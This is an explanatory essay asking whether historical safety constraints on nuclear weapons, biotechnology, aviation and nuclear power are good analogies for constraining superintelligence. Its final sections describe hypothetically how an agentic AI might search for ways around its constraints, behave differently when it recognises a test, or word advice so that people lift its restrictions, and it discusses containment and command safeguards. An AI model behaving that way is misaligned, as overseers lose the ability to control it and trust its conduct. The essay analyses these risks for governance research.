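# Where technology safety precedents fail as analogies for constraining superintelligence

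## What does the argument from past technologies claim, and how can it be tested?

Superintelligence means an AI system that surpasses the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, including strategy and research. A signatory of the October 2025 public statement against superintelligence research points out in Asia Times that the leading AI companies have stated their goal of building one. Many people who fear such a system, and some who are trying to build it, want safety constraints on it. A safety constraint is a limit on what a technology may do, or on how anyone may build it, that people accept to reduce danger and not to improve performance. An example is a speed limiter on a lorry. For an AI system, the constraint might be a rule that it must get human approval before acting, or a ban on letting it redesign itself.

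Constraints usually reduce a system's speed, power or usefulness. For example, a system that has to wait for approval is slower than one that doesn't. The share its owners give up is the capability cost, which AI researchers also call the alignment tax or safety tax. Owners who accept this loss can fall behind unconstrained rivals, meaning competitors, human or AI, that accept no constraint or much less of it, but nobody falls behind if everybody accepts the loss.

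People inside the industry share this worry. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), which introduced Microsoft AI's new superintelligence team, describes a collective action problem in which less safe versions of superintelligence might "develop faster and operate more freely". Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, adds that because the system keeps improving, its makers have to keep containing it forever, and so does every other lab, start-up and government. He writes that he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to how that could work.

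If a constrained superintelligence loses to a less constrained one whenever the two coexist, the constraint can last only in a world where no such rival ever appears, and somebody must be powerful enough to ensure that. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) calls such a world order a singleton. It has a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. The idea is broader than world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that had spread until everyone enforced it on everyone else.

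Bostrom supplies most of the parts of an argument that controlling AI requires a singleton, though he does not make that argument in that note. He says a singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve, and he lists dangerous arms races first. An agency with a decisive lead in AI could also use that lead to stop others from catching up. He also acknowledges that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it and nobody outside can correct it, whereas a single bad state's neighbours may overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants.

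So it matters a good deal whether the worry is correct. If constrained superintelligences could compete with less constrained ones, nobody would need to risk relying on a singleton to keep AI safe.

### The argument from precedent

The main reason to think that people who constrain superintelligence could still compete is that people have built dangerous things before, put limits on them and carried on competing. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists technologies that she thinks have substantial economic value but that societies have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, gene drives, human cloning, geoengineering and a great deal of medical research. She is struck that countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of humans, without any explicit agreement, though she believes it would make them more competitive. She concludes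 only that it is ordinary for a society to hold a technology back, and that people who treat this as unheard-of are mistaken.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a bolder case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They grant that races to the bottom on safety are extremely common, from steamboats to meatpacking to early aviation, but argue that these races end once regulation makes companies bear the costs of their own carelessness. They argue that safer self-driving car companies have done better in the market. They also point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but never raced in the same way to build nuclear power, whose accidents mostly harm the country where they happen.

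Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument and reject superintelligence as a useful concept, so anyone who applies their examples to superintelligence goes further than they do. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's direct reply, disputes that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible. It also disputes that people can manage the risk by control alone, without giving the system acceptable goals.

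Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, uses aviation differently. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he says that nobody in 1960 would have put a thousand people on an untested transatlantic jet, and that airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering. The magazine's editors added a note that the trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. With this comparison, LeCun addresses whether engineers can make a dangerous machine safe at all, but not the problem of rivals who skip the engineering.

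Put together and made explicit, the argument from precedent runs like this:

1. Societies have placed safety constraints on dangerous technologies.
2. Those who accepted the constraints did not lose to those who refused them.
3. Superintelligence is like those technologies in the respects that matter.
4. Therefore societies can constrain superintelligence without the constrained side losing.

Grace's list is mostly evidence for the first premise, and Narayanan and Kapoor add evidence for the second. The premise that AI is like past technologies draws the most criticism. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, find the differences between AI and nuclear weapons more significant than the similarities. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), call it "conceptually flawed" to base AI policy on the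 nuclear analogy. Both pieces are about governing AI in general, and many of their objections are to copying nuclear institutions. Whether those objections also apply to the argument above depends on which differences matter to it.

### Which differences count

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a standard form for arguments by analogy. A source, which we know about, resembles a target, which we want to know about, in certain known respects. The source also has a further feature, Q, so the target plausibly has Q too, or something like it. In the argument from precedent, the source is the set of past technologies, the target is superintelligence, and Q is constraint without competitive loss.

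In 1921, John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities between the source of an analogy (here, a past technology) and its target (superintelligence) the positive analogy, and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, later put source and target side by side in a two-column table, where each row compares the two and each column shows how the features of one are related, especially which cause which.

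If nuclear weapons are the source, the positive analogy includes the fact that nuclear technology and AI both have peaceful and violent uses. The negative analogy includes the fact that a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, while anyone can copy a finished AI model. The neutral part is large. For example, being first to build nuclear weapons did not settle the contest permanently, but nobody knows whether the same would hold for superintelligence, because nobody has watched two superintelligences compete.

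Counting similarities and differences doesn't show whether an analogy holds, because many of both have no bearing on the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer from this real similarity that congruent line segments do too.

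Hesse's own answer was to require that there be no essential difference, meaning that the properties and causal relations central to the source must not be among the known differences. For instance, physicists once modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid. Conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow, so the analogy became unacceptable on Hesse's account when they discovered that heat is not conserved. Her rule is too strict because it ignores the analogy's purpose. Rectangles and boxes differ in something as basic as their number of dimensions, but the fact that a square encloses the most area of any rectangle with a given perimeter is still a good reason to suspect that a cube encloses the most volume of any box with a given surface area.

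In *By Parallel Reasoning*, Bartha (2009) proposes a test that depends on the particular argument. Whoever offers the analogy must say what connects the known similarities to the inferred feature Q in the source, and give some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target. A difference between source and target is critical if it breaks that connection. Otherwise, the argument survives. So a difference between superintelligence and an earlier technology defeats the argument only if the earlier success depended on the feature that differs.

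In 1932 the House of Lords held a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because there was a dead snail in the bottle. It reasoned that carelessness in making the drink could foreseeably harm the customer, who had no chance to examine it first. A court later applied the same principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair work had made a lift collapse, although a lift has almost nothing in common with ginger beer. Another court refused to apply it for a workman injured by a defective crane, which is far more like a lift than a soft drink is, because he had been able to examine the crane and even knew about the defects. The cases were decided by whether the injured person had a chance to examine the object, regardless of how much the objects resembled each other.

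The differences critics list between AI and past technologies weaken the argument from precedent only if past constraints depended on the features that differ. Klyman and Piliero's table records that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is becoming much cheaper, which matters only if past constraints worked because few could afford to break them. The table also records that the private sector leads AI development, which matters only if past constraints worked because governments ran the programmes. Each difference has to be checked against the history, and some will turn out not to weaken the argument.

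An analogy can also support a weak conclusion more easily than a strong one. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued from the similarities between the Earth and other planets that it was not unreasonable to think they had inhabitants. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected the argument because people knew so little about the other planets. Susan Stebbing, a twentieth-century logician, judged it less harshly because Reid had claimed so little. Grace's conclusion, that restraint deserves serious thought, is similarly weak and can survive many differences between the cases. The claim that a constrained superintelligence would be able to compete with unconstrained ones is much stronger and much easier to undermine. When an analogy fails, its conclusion loses that support but may still be true on other grounds.

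### What researchers have done with the nuclear comparison

Nuclear weapons are the precedent people cite most often. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that explicitly use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and sorts them into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology, when scientists could see the bomb coming and tried to slow or control it. The second is international security, where researchers borrow ideas such as deterrence. The third is international institutions and agreements, where the favourite model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The fourth, which has the newest group of works, is domestic safety regulation, where researchers look to the rules for nuclear power stations.

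Several differences between AI and nuclear technology recur in these works. AI is software, while nuclear technology depends on physical material. AI is progressing at unprecedented speed. Private companies dominate its development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. Outsiders would find it very hard to monitor AI or verify compliance with an agreement. The world also has no shared view of AI's danger comparable to the one about nuclear weapons that followed Hiroshima. Critics of the analogy add that AI is a general-purpose technology, unlike nuclear weapons.

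Nearly all of these concern whether governments could set up a rule and enforce it. Hatz's list of recurring differences doesn't include the possibility that a superintelligence might act on its own, or that those who obeyed the rule might fall behind those who didn't. This is probably because the works she reviews are about people governing AI, and only a few of them look ahead to rival superintelligences. The differences that come up most often are not necessarily the ones that matter most for the argument from precedent.

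Hatz's central finding is that the nuclear comparison is useful in ways that don't depend on close similarity. It gives researchers a developed vocabulary for strategic competition. It offers warnings, such as the failure of the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to lock in American dominance. It makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because serious people have made equally ambitious ones before. Researchers can also learn from the differences, for example by working out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

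All this seems right, but it does not support the argument from precedent, which needs an outcome to carry over from one technology to another. Hatz herself says that transferring nuclear policies directly would require a close similarity that her other uses of the comparison do not. Her sample also consists of authors who set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, so it cannot show how many others considered the comparison and dropped it.

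She also reports a basic difficulty with the test. There has been only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it with a feature changed, so it is hard to tell which features the outcome depended on. Aviation, biological weapons and genetic engineering help a little, because they differ from nuclear weapons and from one another.

### Four questions for the precedents

The earlier successes may have depended on four features in particular: whether people were constraining a tool or an agent, how much they gave up by doing so, who their rivals were, and whether a defector could have won outright.

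Des Browne, a former British Defence Secretary, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that a nuclear weapon is "an instrument rather than an agent". It cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, and he expects superintelligent systems to be capable of all three. LeCun predicts in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that even if AI systems become better than humans at scientific research, "we will still be their boss". The difference Browne describes is critical if past constraints held partly because the technology could not work against them, but it may not be if they held for other reasons.

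A company will accept a rule that cuts its performance by 2% but fight one that cuts it by half. If the celebrated constraints of the past all reduced performance only slightly, they show that such constraints can last, but leave open whether more demanding ones can.

A state also has more options when it can count, watch and threaten its rivals than when it faces hundreds of hidden ones. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no single ingredient comparable to plutonium or enriched uranium that a few suppliers could withhold from everyone else. Klyman and Piliero partly disagree, since advanced chips are scarce and the United States and China control most of the world's supply of computing power, but they too think that a model is nearly impossible to contain once somebody has built it.

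The last question is how much a defector stood to gain. Winning outright means gaining enough power over all competitors that they can no longer resist or recover. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that nobody won electricity in this sense. Thomas Edison got rich, but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country has electric power. In such a contest, a careful competitor can come second and catch up later. Horowitz and Kahn think that most AI is like this, with a value that rises gradually with performance. But they allow that superintelligence, which they regard as an ambiguous and unproven idea, might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage. In that case, a constrained party that fell behind even once could lose permanently, so a precedent in which the slower side had decades to recover would give it little reassurance.

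## Why did earlier safety constraints not cost their adopters the competition?

People often cite five constraints to argue that a careful competitor doesn't have to lose: coded locks on nuclear weapons, the American renunciation of biological weapons, the 1963 Partial Test Ban, the pause on recombinant DNA research in 1974–75, and the certification of aircraft. The adopters of all five stayed competitive. We could expect the same of a constrained superintelligence only if whatever protected those adopters would also protect it.

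### Locks that opened on command

By 1962 the United States had stationed thousands of nuclear weapons in Western Europe, many of them for its NATO allies to use in a war. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a psychotic individual might try to fire one. President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way. On 6 June 1962 he ordered locks, later known as permissive action links, for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those of American units.

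The order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), came with a memo by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Warheads for longer-range missiles and most aircraft bombs would get an electromechanical lock, which kept the weapon inoperable until it received a preset number. Bombs that engineers couldn't easily refit would get a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Wiesner thought the locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter soldiers from using a weapon without authority in a crisis. They would not fully protect a weapon captured by a foreign power unless it destroyed itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock.

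The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. But Wiesner pointed out that commanders could hold the lock's combination at any level of command. In an emergency they could release it to the American custodian in the field, and the weapon would be as ready as it had been without a lock. He also thought the locks were so simple that they would not make the weapons less reliable. The Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the fullest programme would cost about $23 million and expected to finish it by August 1964. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) then gave it top priority.

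The locks on American nuclear weapons gave the Soviet Union almost nothing to exploit. The United States had more than 25,000 warheads against a few thousand Soviet ones, so a handful that failed to unlock in time would hardly have changed the outcome of a war. The locks even helped American deployment, since Kennedy had put further transfers to the allies on hold until the locks were available.

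Some evidence suggests that an armed service may weaken a lock it thinks might slow it down. Blair (2015) maintains that until 1977 the crews of Minuteman missiles in U.S. silos had to set an unlocking panel to eight zeroes before launch, and that all of them knew the code. The Air Force denies this. The panel controlled the missile's launch and was separate from the locks inside the weapons in Europe. If Blair is right, the Air Force accepted a constraint and then weakened it so much that it would hardly slow a launch, which also removed most of its value.

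### Weapons and tests that the superpowers could spare

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, which dated from the Second World War. The United States gave up all methods of biological warfare and kept only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. It lost its stockpile and the option of responding to a biological attack with biological weapons.

The United States gave up little military advantage when it renounced biological weapons. They take days to disable anyone, depend on the weather, and can spread to the attacker's own troops. The United States could also threaten nuclear retaliation against anyone who used them. It had a reason to want them eliminated everywhere, because they are far cheaper than nuclear weapons and American research was showing poorer countries how to make them. The Soviet Union secretly enlarged its own programme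 after signing the 1972 treaty banning them, but the United States had nuclear weapons and could manage without a matching programme.

The Partial Test Ban differed in that both superpowers gave up the same thing at the same time. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could no longer test the largest bombs or study how high-altitude explosions affect radar and missiles, but they could still test underground. That was enough for most weapon design, and the United States carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before.

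France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. These unconstrained rivals gained very little on the superpowers, which had begun with an enormous lead and were still improving their own weapons through underground tests. The treaty may even have suited the superpowers. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that they used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the international system. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) lists advantage, alongside disarmament and stability, as one of the purposes for which states negotiate. When a state accepts a limit because it expects the limit to hurt others more, its later success is poor evidence that limits don't harm those who accept them.

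### Rules for every competitor, and customers who wanted them

Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from animal viruses. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, researchers agreed to resume most of the work under physical and biological containment that matched the risk. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

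The pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, in a field that few laboratories had yet entered. Competing laboratories stopped too. A scientist who carried on would have needed funding and space in journals, and most reviewers had agreed to wait.

The guidelines did affect one race. In 1978, Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard and scientists working with the new company Genentech were both trying to make bacteria produce human insulin, and both followed the guidelines. Gilbert's team was working with a natural human gene, so it had to take the experiment to a maximum-security laboratory at Porton Down in England. The scientists working with Genentech assembled the gene chemically, which the guidelines restricted much less, and they succeeded first. The rules were only part of the reason Gilbert lost, because his attempt also failed due to contamination.

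In aviation the constraint is permanent. A manufacturer may not sell an airliner for commercial service until a government has certified its design, which takes years of analysis and test flights. The American industry asked for federal regulation in the 1920s because passengers were afraid of crashes. A foreign manufacturer gains nothing by skipping certification, because airlines in the main markets can't fly its aircraft until they meet similar standards.

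Airlines and passengers also punish unsafe aircraft directly. The British de Havilland Comet, which had passed the tests of its day, became the first jet airliner in service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954 because of metal fatigue. By the time a redesigned version was flying passengers across the Atlantic in 1958, Boeing's 707 was arriving, and Boeing took most of the market. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX later killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months or more, and the crashes and grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that safer self-driving car companies have done better in the market relies on the same mechanism.

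Safety can help an airline compete because its passengers would die in a crash. They have a strong reason to prefer safer aircraft, and airlines know this. Buyers have much less reason to pay for safety when a product mainly endangers other people, so the aviation precedent applies only to dangers that fall on the user.

### Nuclear power, where the rules were expensive

All five constraints so far either put little burden on the party that accepted them or applied equally to its competitors. American nuclear power is a harder case. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws on case studies by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger, estimates that American safety oversight increased the cost of building a plant tenfold.

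A tenfold increase in reactor costs is near the top of the recorded range. In a 2016 survey, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that American reactors begun around 1967 cost roughly $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars and excluding interest. Most of the reactors still under construction during the 1979 Three Mile Island accident ended up costing $3,000 to $6,000 per kilowatt, about three to ten times as much. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which began operating in 2023 and 2024, cost more than $30 billion, compared with an early estimate of about $14 billion.

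Researchers dispute how much of this increase regulation caused. In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues broke down the costs of American plants and traced more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to things other than hardware, such as the supervision of labour. They found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. Lovering and her colleagues also found that costs fell in South Korea, which regulates its reactors too but built the same designs repeatedly. People who blame regulation can reply that changing rules are a large part of why building sites need so much supervision. AI Impacts adds that from about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants being built, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Regulation seems to have been a substantial cause of the increase,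 though apparently nobody has shown that it caused all of it.

The nuclear industry stalled, but the United States lost no wider contest because of it. Utilities burned coal and later gas instead, and a factory runs as well on electricity from a gas plant as on electricity from a reactor. AI Impacts estimates that restrictions on nuclear power have sometimes cost countries tens of billions of dollars a year and led to thousands of deaths a year, partly from coal smoke. American reactor makers also lost much of their export business, in which Russia now leads. These losses were spread out, and they did not give another country power over the United States.

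This makes nuclear power the best precedent of the six for an expensive constraint. But much of the benefit of more reactors would have gone to public health, and no company could have collected it as revenue, so it is hard to say how tempted anybody was. AI Impacts itself calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

### When do states accept restraint?

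Some of these explanations come from looking back at a handful of cases, and it is easy to find a reason for each case in hindsight. Two broader theories, both drawn from the history of arms control, help indicate which reasons matter most.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that limits on weapons are most likely to succeed when they are both desirable and feasible. States want a limit when a weapon seems horrible compared with its military value, for example because it may cause needless suffering, kill civilians indiscriminately or threaten the political order. A limit is feasible when the line between permitted and forbidden is clear, states can comply and check that others do, and only a few states have to agree.

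Military value matters most of all these factors. States have largely given up chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which are more horrible, because nuclear weapons are much more effective. Many successful bans therefore cover weapons that were not much use. Others leave a substitute, such as the ban on permanently blinding lasers, which has held partly because armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

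Scharre and Lamberth argue that states sometimes give up weapons that are useful. Gas has some military value even against prepared troops, since it forces them to fight in masks that restrict their breathing and vision and worsen their aim. Most states have refrained from using it anyway, partly because they fear an enemy would reply with gas. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate in kind. These states gave up a real military advantage, but each could resume using gas as soon as an enemy did, and none risked permanent defeat by waiting to see whether one would.

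Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons, when building them up often leaves both sides roughly where they started but with less money. They argue that the main obstacle is how much inspections reveal. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state can let inspectors in to prove that it isn't cheating. The difficulty is that an inspection thorough enough to reassure the other side may also show it where to strike.

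In their model, one state might arm and the other watches it. A deal deters secret arming when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, W is what the cheater could expect from a conflict once armed, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and k is what the effort costs. The left-hand side is what the cheater stands to lose. S is the total value the deal saves by avoiding arming and conflict, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. The discount factor δ, less than 1, measures how much the states value the next period compared with this one.

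Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.95, S is 4, W − V is 15 and k is 0.1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, the watching state needs to detect it at least 28% of the time. If the chance of success doubles to 20% and nothing else changes, the required detection rate rises to about 65%.

This sets a minimum for transparency. Security limits how much transparency a deal can allow, because inspections also improve the watching state's prospects in a war. Beyond some point, that state would do better to attack or arm than to keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than this limit, no deal is possible.

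Before 2003, Iraq could have shown that it had given up its forbidden weapons only by opening the presidential palaces and the office that hid its weapons programmes. Saddam Hussein lived in those palaces and the same office ran his personal security, while the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. He obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that he had something to hide. Compliance was much easier to check for large warships, which take years to build in open shipyards where any spy can see them. The great powers limited these ships between the world wars but reached no agreement on armies or aircraft. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban land-based intermediate-range missiles only after giving up on inspections anywhere at any time. They settled on more limited access, with a sensor at one factory that could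 recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of others.

The theory also fits several of the cases above. Nobody needed to inspect American locks, because the United States was protecting itself against its own side. The test ban covered explosions that the superpowers could detect from outside each other's territory. It left out underground tests, which they could not reliably tell from earthquakes without inspections they failed to agree on.

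Scharre and Lamberth argue that a sufficiently valuable weapon is very hard to give up, but in Coe and Vaynman's model, a weapon's value alone can't prevent a deal. If inspection revealed no other secrets, two states could always agree, even over a weapon that would be decisive and that one of them could build quickly. The watching state would learn of any cheating at once and respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by making one.

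That is encouraging for anyone who wants to constrain superintelligence, but it depends on the model's explicit assumption that each period is short, so a state can complete only a modest amount of arming before the other can react. The result also assumes that the response without a deal was tolerable. If a rival could gain a decisive lead faster than anybody could respond, the constrained side would lose even if it detected the rival's move instantly.

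### How many cases of restraint are there?

The cases discussed so far are the famous ones, and they may be a small part of the record. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has been collecting examples of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Maas counts about 160 candidate cases and says many need much more investigation.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives several examples of technological restraint. Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, proposed a weapon with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and nobody built it. The United States stopped trying to use weather control as a weapon after treaties forbade it. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms for 250 years.

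Maas thinks people underestimate how common such cases are. People remember new weapons and broken treaties more easily than machines that nobody built, which are barely recorded, if at all. When a government drops a promising technology because of its dangers, later observers tend to assume it would never have worked. He concludes that states have shown more restraint than one would expect if they were pursuing their rational interests, and more than people at the time often expected.

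Maas is probably right that there are more cases of technological restraint than most people realise. But a case supports the argument from precedent only if the technology was tempting, people held back because of its danger, and a rival was free to go ahead. Many cases on his list don't qualify. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but the heavy, short-range batteries of the time explain it at least as well. He also counts radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. *Death Dust*, a comparative history of national programmes to develop them, asks whether such weapons are fundamentally inefficient and easy to counter. If they are, giving them up took little restraint. AI Impacts keeps a similar list,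 which also includes cases its researchers have not investigated, such as the delay in nuclear weapons research early in the Second World War.

Maas also has doubts, published in Verfassungsblog, about applying the record of past restraint to AI. Restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He considers these features absent or weaker for AI, and he says the history offers no blueprint for a reliable policy.

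### The selection problem

Even if all 160 cases are genuine, it is hard to draw conclusions from them because states choose which constraints to accept. If states mostly accept constraints that require little sacrifice, we would expect a long record of harmless constraints, whatever would happen to a state that accepted one requiring a large sacrifice.

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) made this objection to scholars who had noticed that states usually keep their treaties even when nobody punishes violations. It describes an imaginary school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But orchestras that rehearse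 less may have switched to easier pieces, so she can learn very little from counting mistakes unless she allows for the difficulty of the music.

A treaty's difficulty can be judged by its depth of cooperation, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Many famous agreements were shallow. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972, froze American land-based missile launchers when the United States wasn't building any more. The second, in 1979, would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol came before states had ratified it.

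They also use a model of tariffs to show why deep agreements should be rare. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and consider cutting them together. As the cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so a harsher punishment is needed to deter cheating. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut. The harshest punishment in the model, a permanent end to cooperation, can sustain a cut of at most about 37%.

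The United States could lock its nuclear weapons, give up biological weapons and move its nuclear tests underground without falling behind its rivals, and geneticists could wait seven months without falling behind theirs. We can therefore learn very little from the five successes about a constraint that would halve a system's capability. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, goes further and ridicules the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals.

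Wartime evidence supports the worry. Scharre and Lamberth describe early twentieth-century attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. Most states held back at first, but the rules proved hard to follow in combat and the restraint collapsed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Downs and colleagues rank as the most ambitious arms agreement of its kind, also had the most violations. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced, and the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Coe and Vaynman count the treaty as a success because spies could see a battleship under construction. These judgements can both be true, because the treaty restrained the number of large ships for over a decade while several signatories cheated on their size.

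One reasonable reply is that some agreements were deep. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapon, and the later strategic arms treaty cut nuclear warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues accept these as possible exceptions, but point out that the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so it is hard to know what it would have done without a treaty. Maas could also reasonably reply that selection hides restraint that required large sacrifices, as well as damaging failures, if historians wrongly dismiss abandoned technologies as unworkable. To support this reply, he would need cases in his collection where someone gave up a large, usable advantage that a rival kept, and the essay doesn't identify any.

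Selection doesn't show that burdensome constraints must fail. Downs and colleagues think they can last with enough enforcement, and that trade is the best example. As trade agreements became more demanding, governments made retaliation against violators quicker and harder to block. Eventually, the World Trade Organization could authorise retaliation unless every member objected. By this reasoning, a burdensome constraint on superintelligence could survive among rivals only if somebody could impose a penalty that outweighed the advantage of breaking it.

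## Does it matter that past constraints bound tools and not agents?

In all the cases so far, the constraint had to hold against people. A lock on a nuclear weapon had to stop a rebellious ally or a deranged soldier, and the test ban had to restrain governments. People worry that a superintelligence would itself try to get around its constraints, which a warhead cannot do. This is why Browne stressed that a nuclear weapon is an instrument.

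A tool stops when a constraint blocks it. A warhead, for example, stays in its bunker until someone enters its code. An agent pursues a goal, so when something blocks it, it may look for another route to the same result. It doesn't have to be conscious to do this. A chess program has no feelings about winning, but it finds another line of attack when its opponent blocks one.

Agency comes in degrees. A chess program searches only over moves on the board, so it can't stop a person from switching it off. A system is harder to constrain when it searches over a wider range of actions, and hardest when it can search for ways to overcome the constraint itself.

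Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the line differently. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, traces Karnofsky's distinction to a 2011 discussion. Karnofsky defined a tool as a system that calculates which action would score best and displays the answer, as Google Maps does with routes, and an agent as one that calculates the action and carries it out. The two definitions usually classify a system the same way. They differ on a program that pays bills without asking but stops if the bank refuses a payment, and on a system that only gives advice but words it so that people lift the system's restrictions. The second system is the one to worry about, although it never acts directly.

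### A lock that has to hold against its own contents

In 1968 the Pentagon required that a nuclear weapon in a fire or plane crash have at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion. Engineers could work towards a figure like that because a fire, unlike an agent, can't search for the weakest part of a bomb.

Suppose a million different sequences of events could happen to a system, and exactly one gets past its safeguards. A random accident has a one-in-a-million chance of following that sequence, but a system that tries 10,000 different sequences a second will find it within 100 seconds. Tests are also less informative for an AI system than for a bomb, because an AI system that can recognise a test may behave differently during it.

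The more capable something is, the stronger the constraints on it must be. The locks of 1962 had to defeat human thieves, who now have better equipment but are no cleverer. Engineers would have to strengthen the constraints on an AI system each time it got better at evading them, as Suleyman warned.

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that analysts have neglected two parts of the nuclear comparison, safety and command and control. She compares the American president, who alone may order a nuclear launch, with the heads of the leading AI companies, who can release models that might eventually harm millions of people. She thinks the comparison is a useful warning about giving one person so much responsibility. But she notes that a launch order kills directly, while a released model does harm indirectly, when people use it maliciously.

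Gibbons is probably right about misuse, but in this comparison AI is still a tool, because one human decides to release it and other humans do the damage. If the AI is an agent, a system of command also has to prevent actions that nobody ordered. Nuclear forces have some experience with this problem, because soldiers are agents too.

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes three kinds of safeguard that nuclear states have developed. Authentication ensures that forces act only on genuine orders. Containment limits how much of the force any one part of the network can reach, so that a single failure doesn't compromise all of it. The third kind checks the orders themselves, for example by requiring two people to agree before a launch. Torges expects commanders to welcome the first two for AI forces, because they protect the commanders' own control, and to resist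 the third.

Containment seems the most useful of these against a system with its own goals, because it limits the damage even if nobody knows what those goals are. Authentication helps only where the weapons themselves check each order, and it does not stop a system that can achieve its goals without those weapons.

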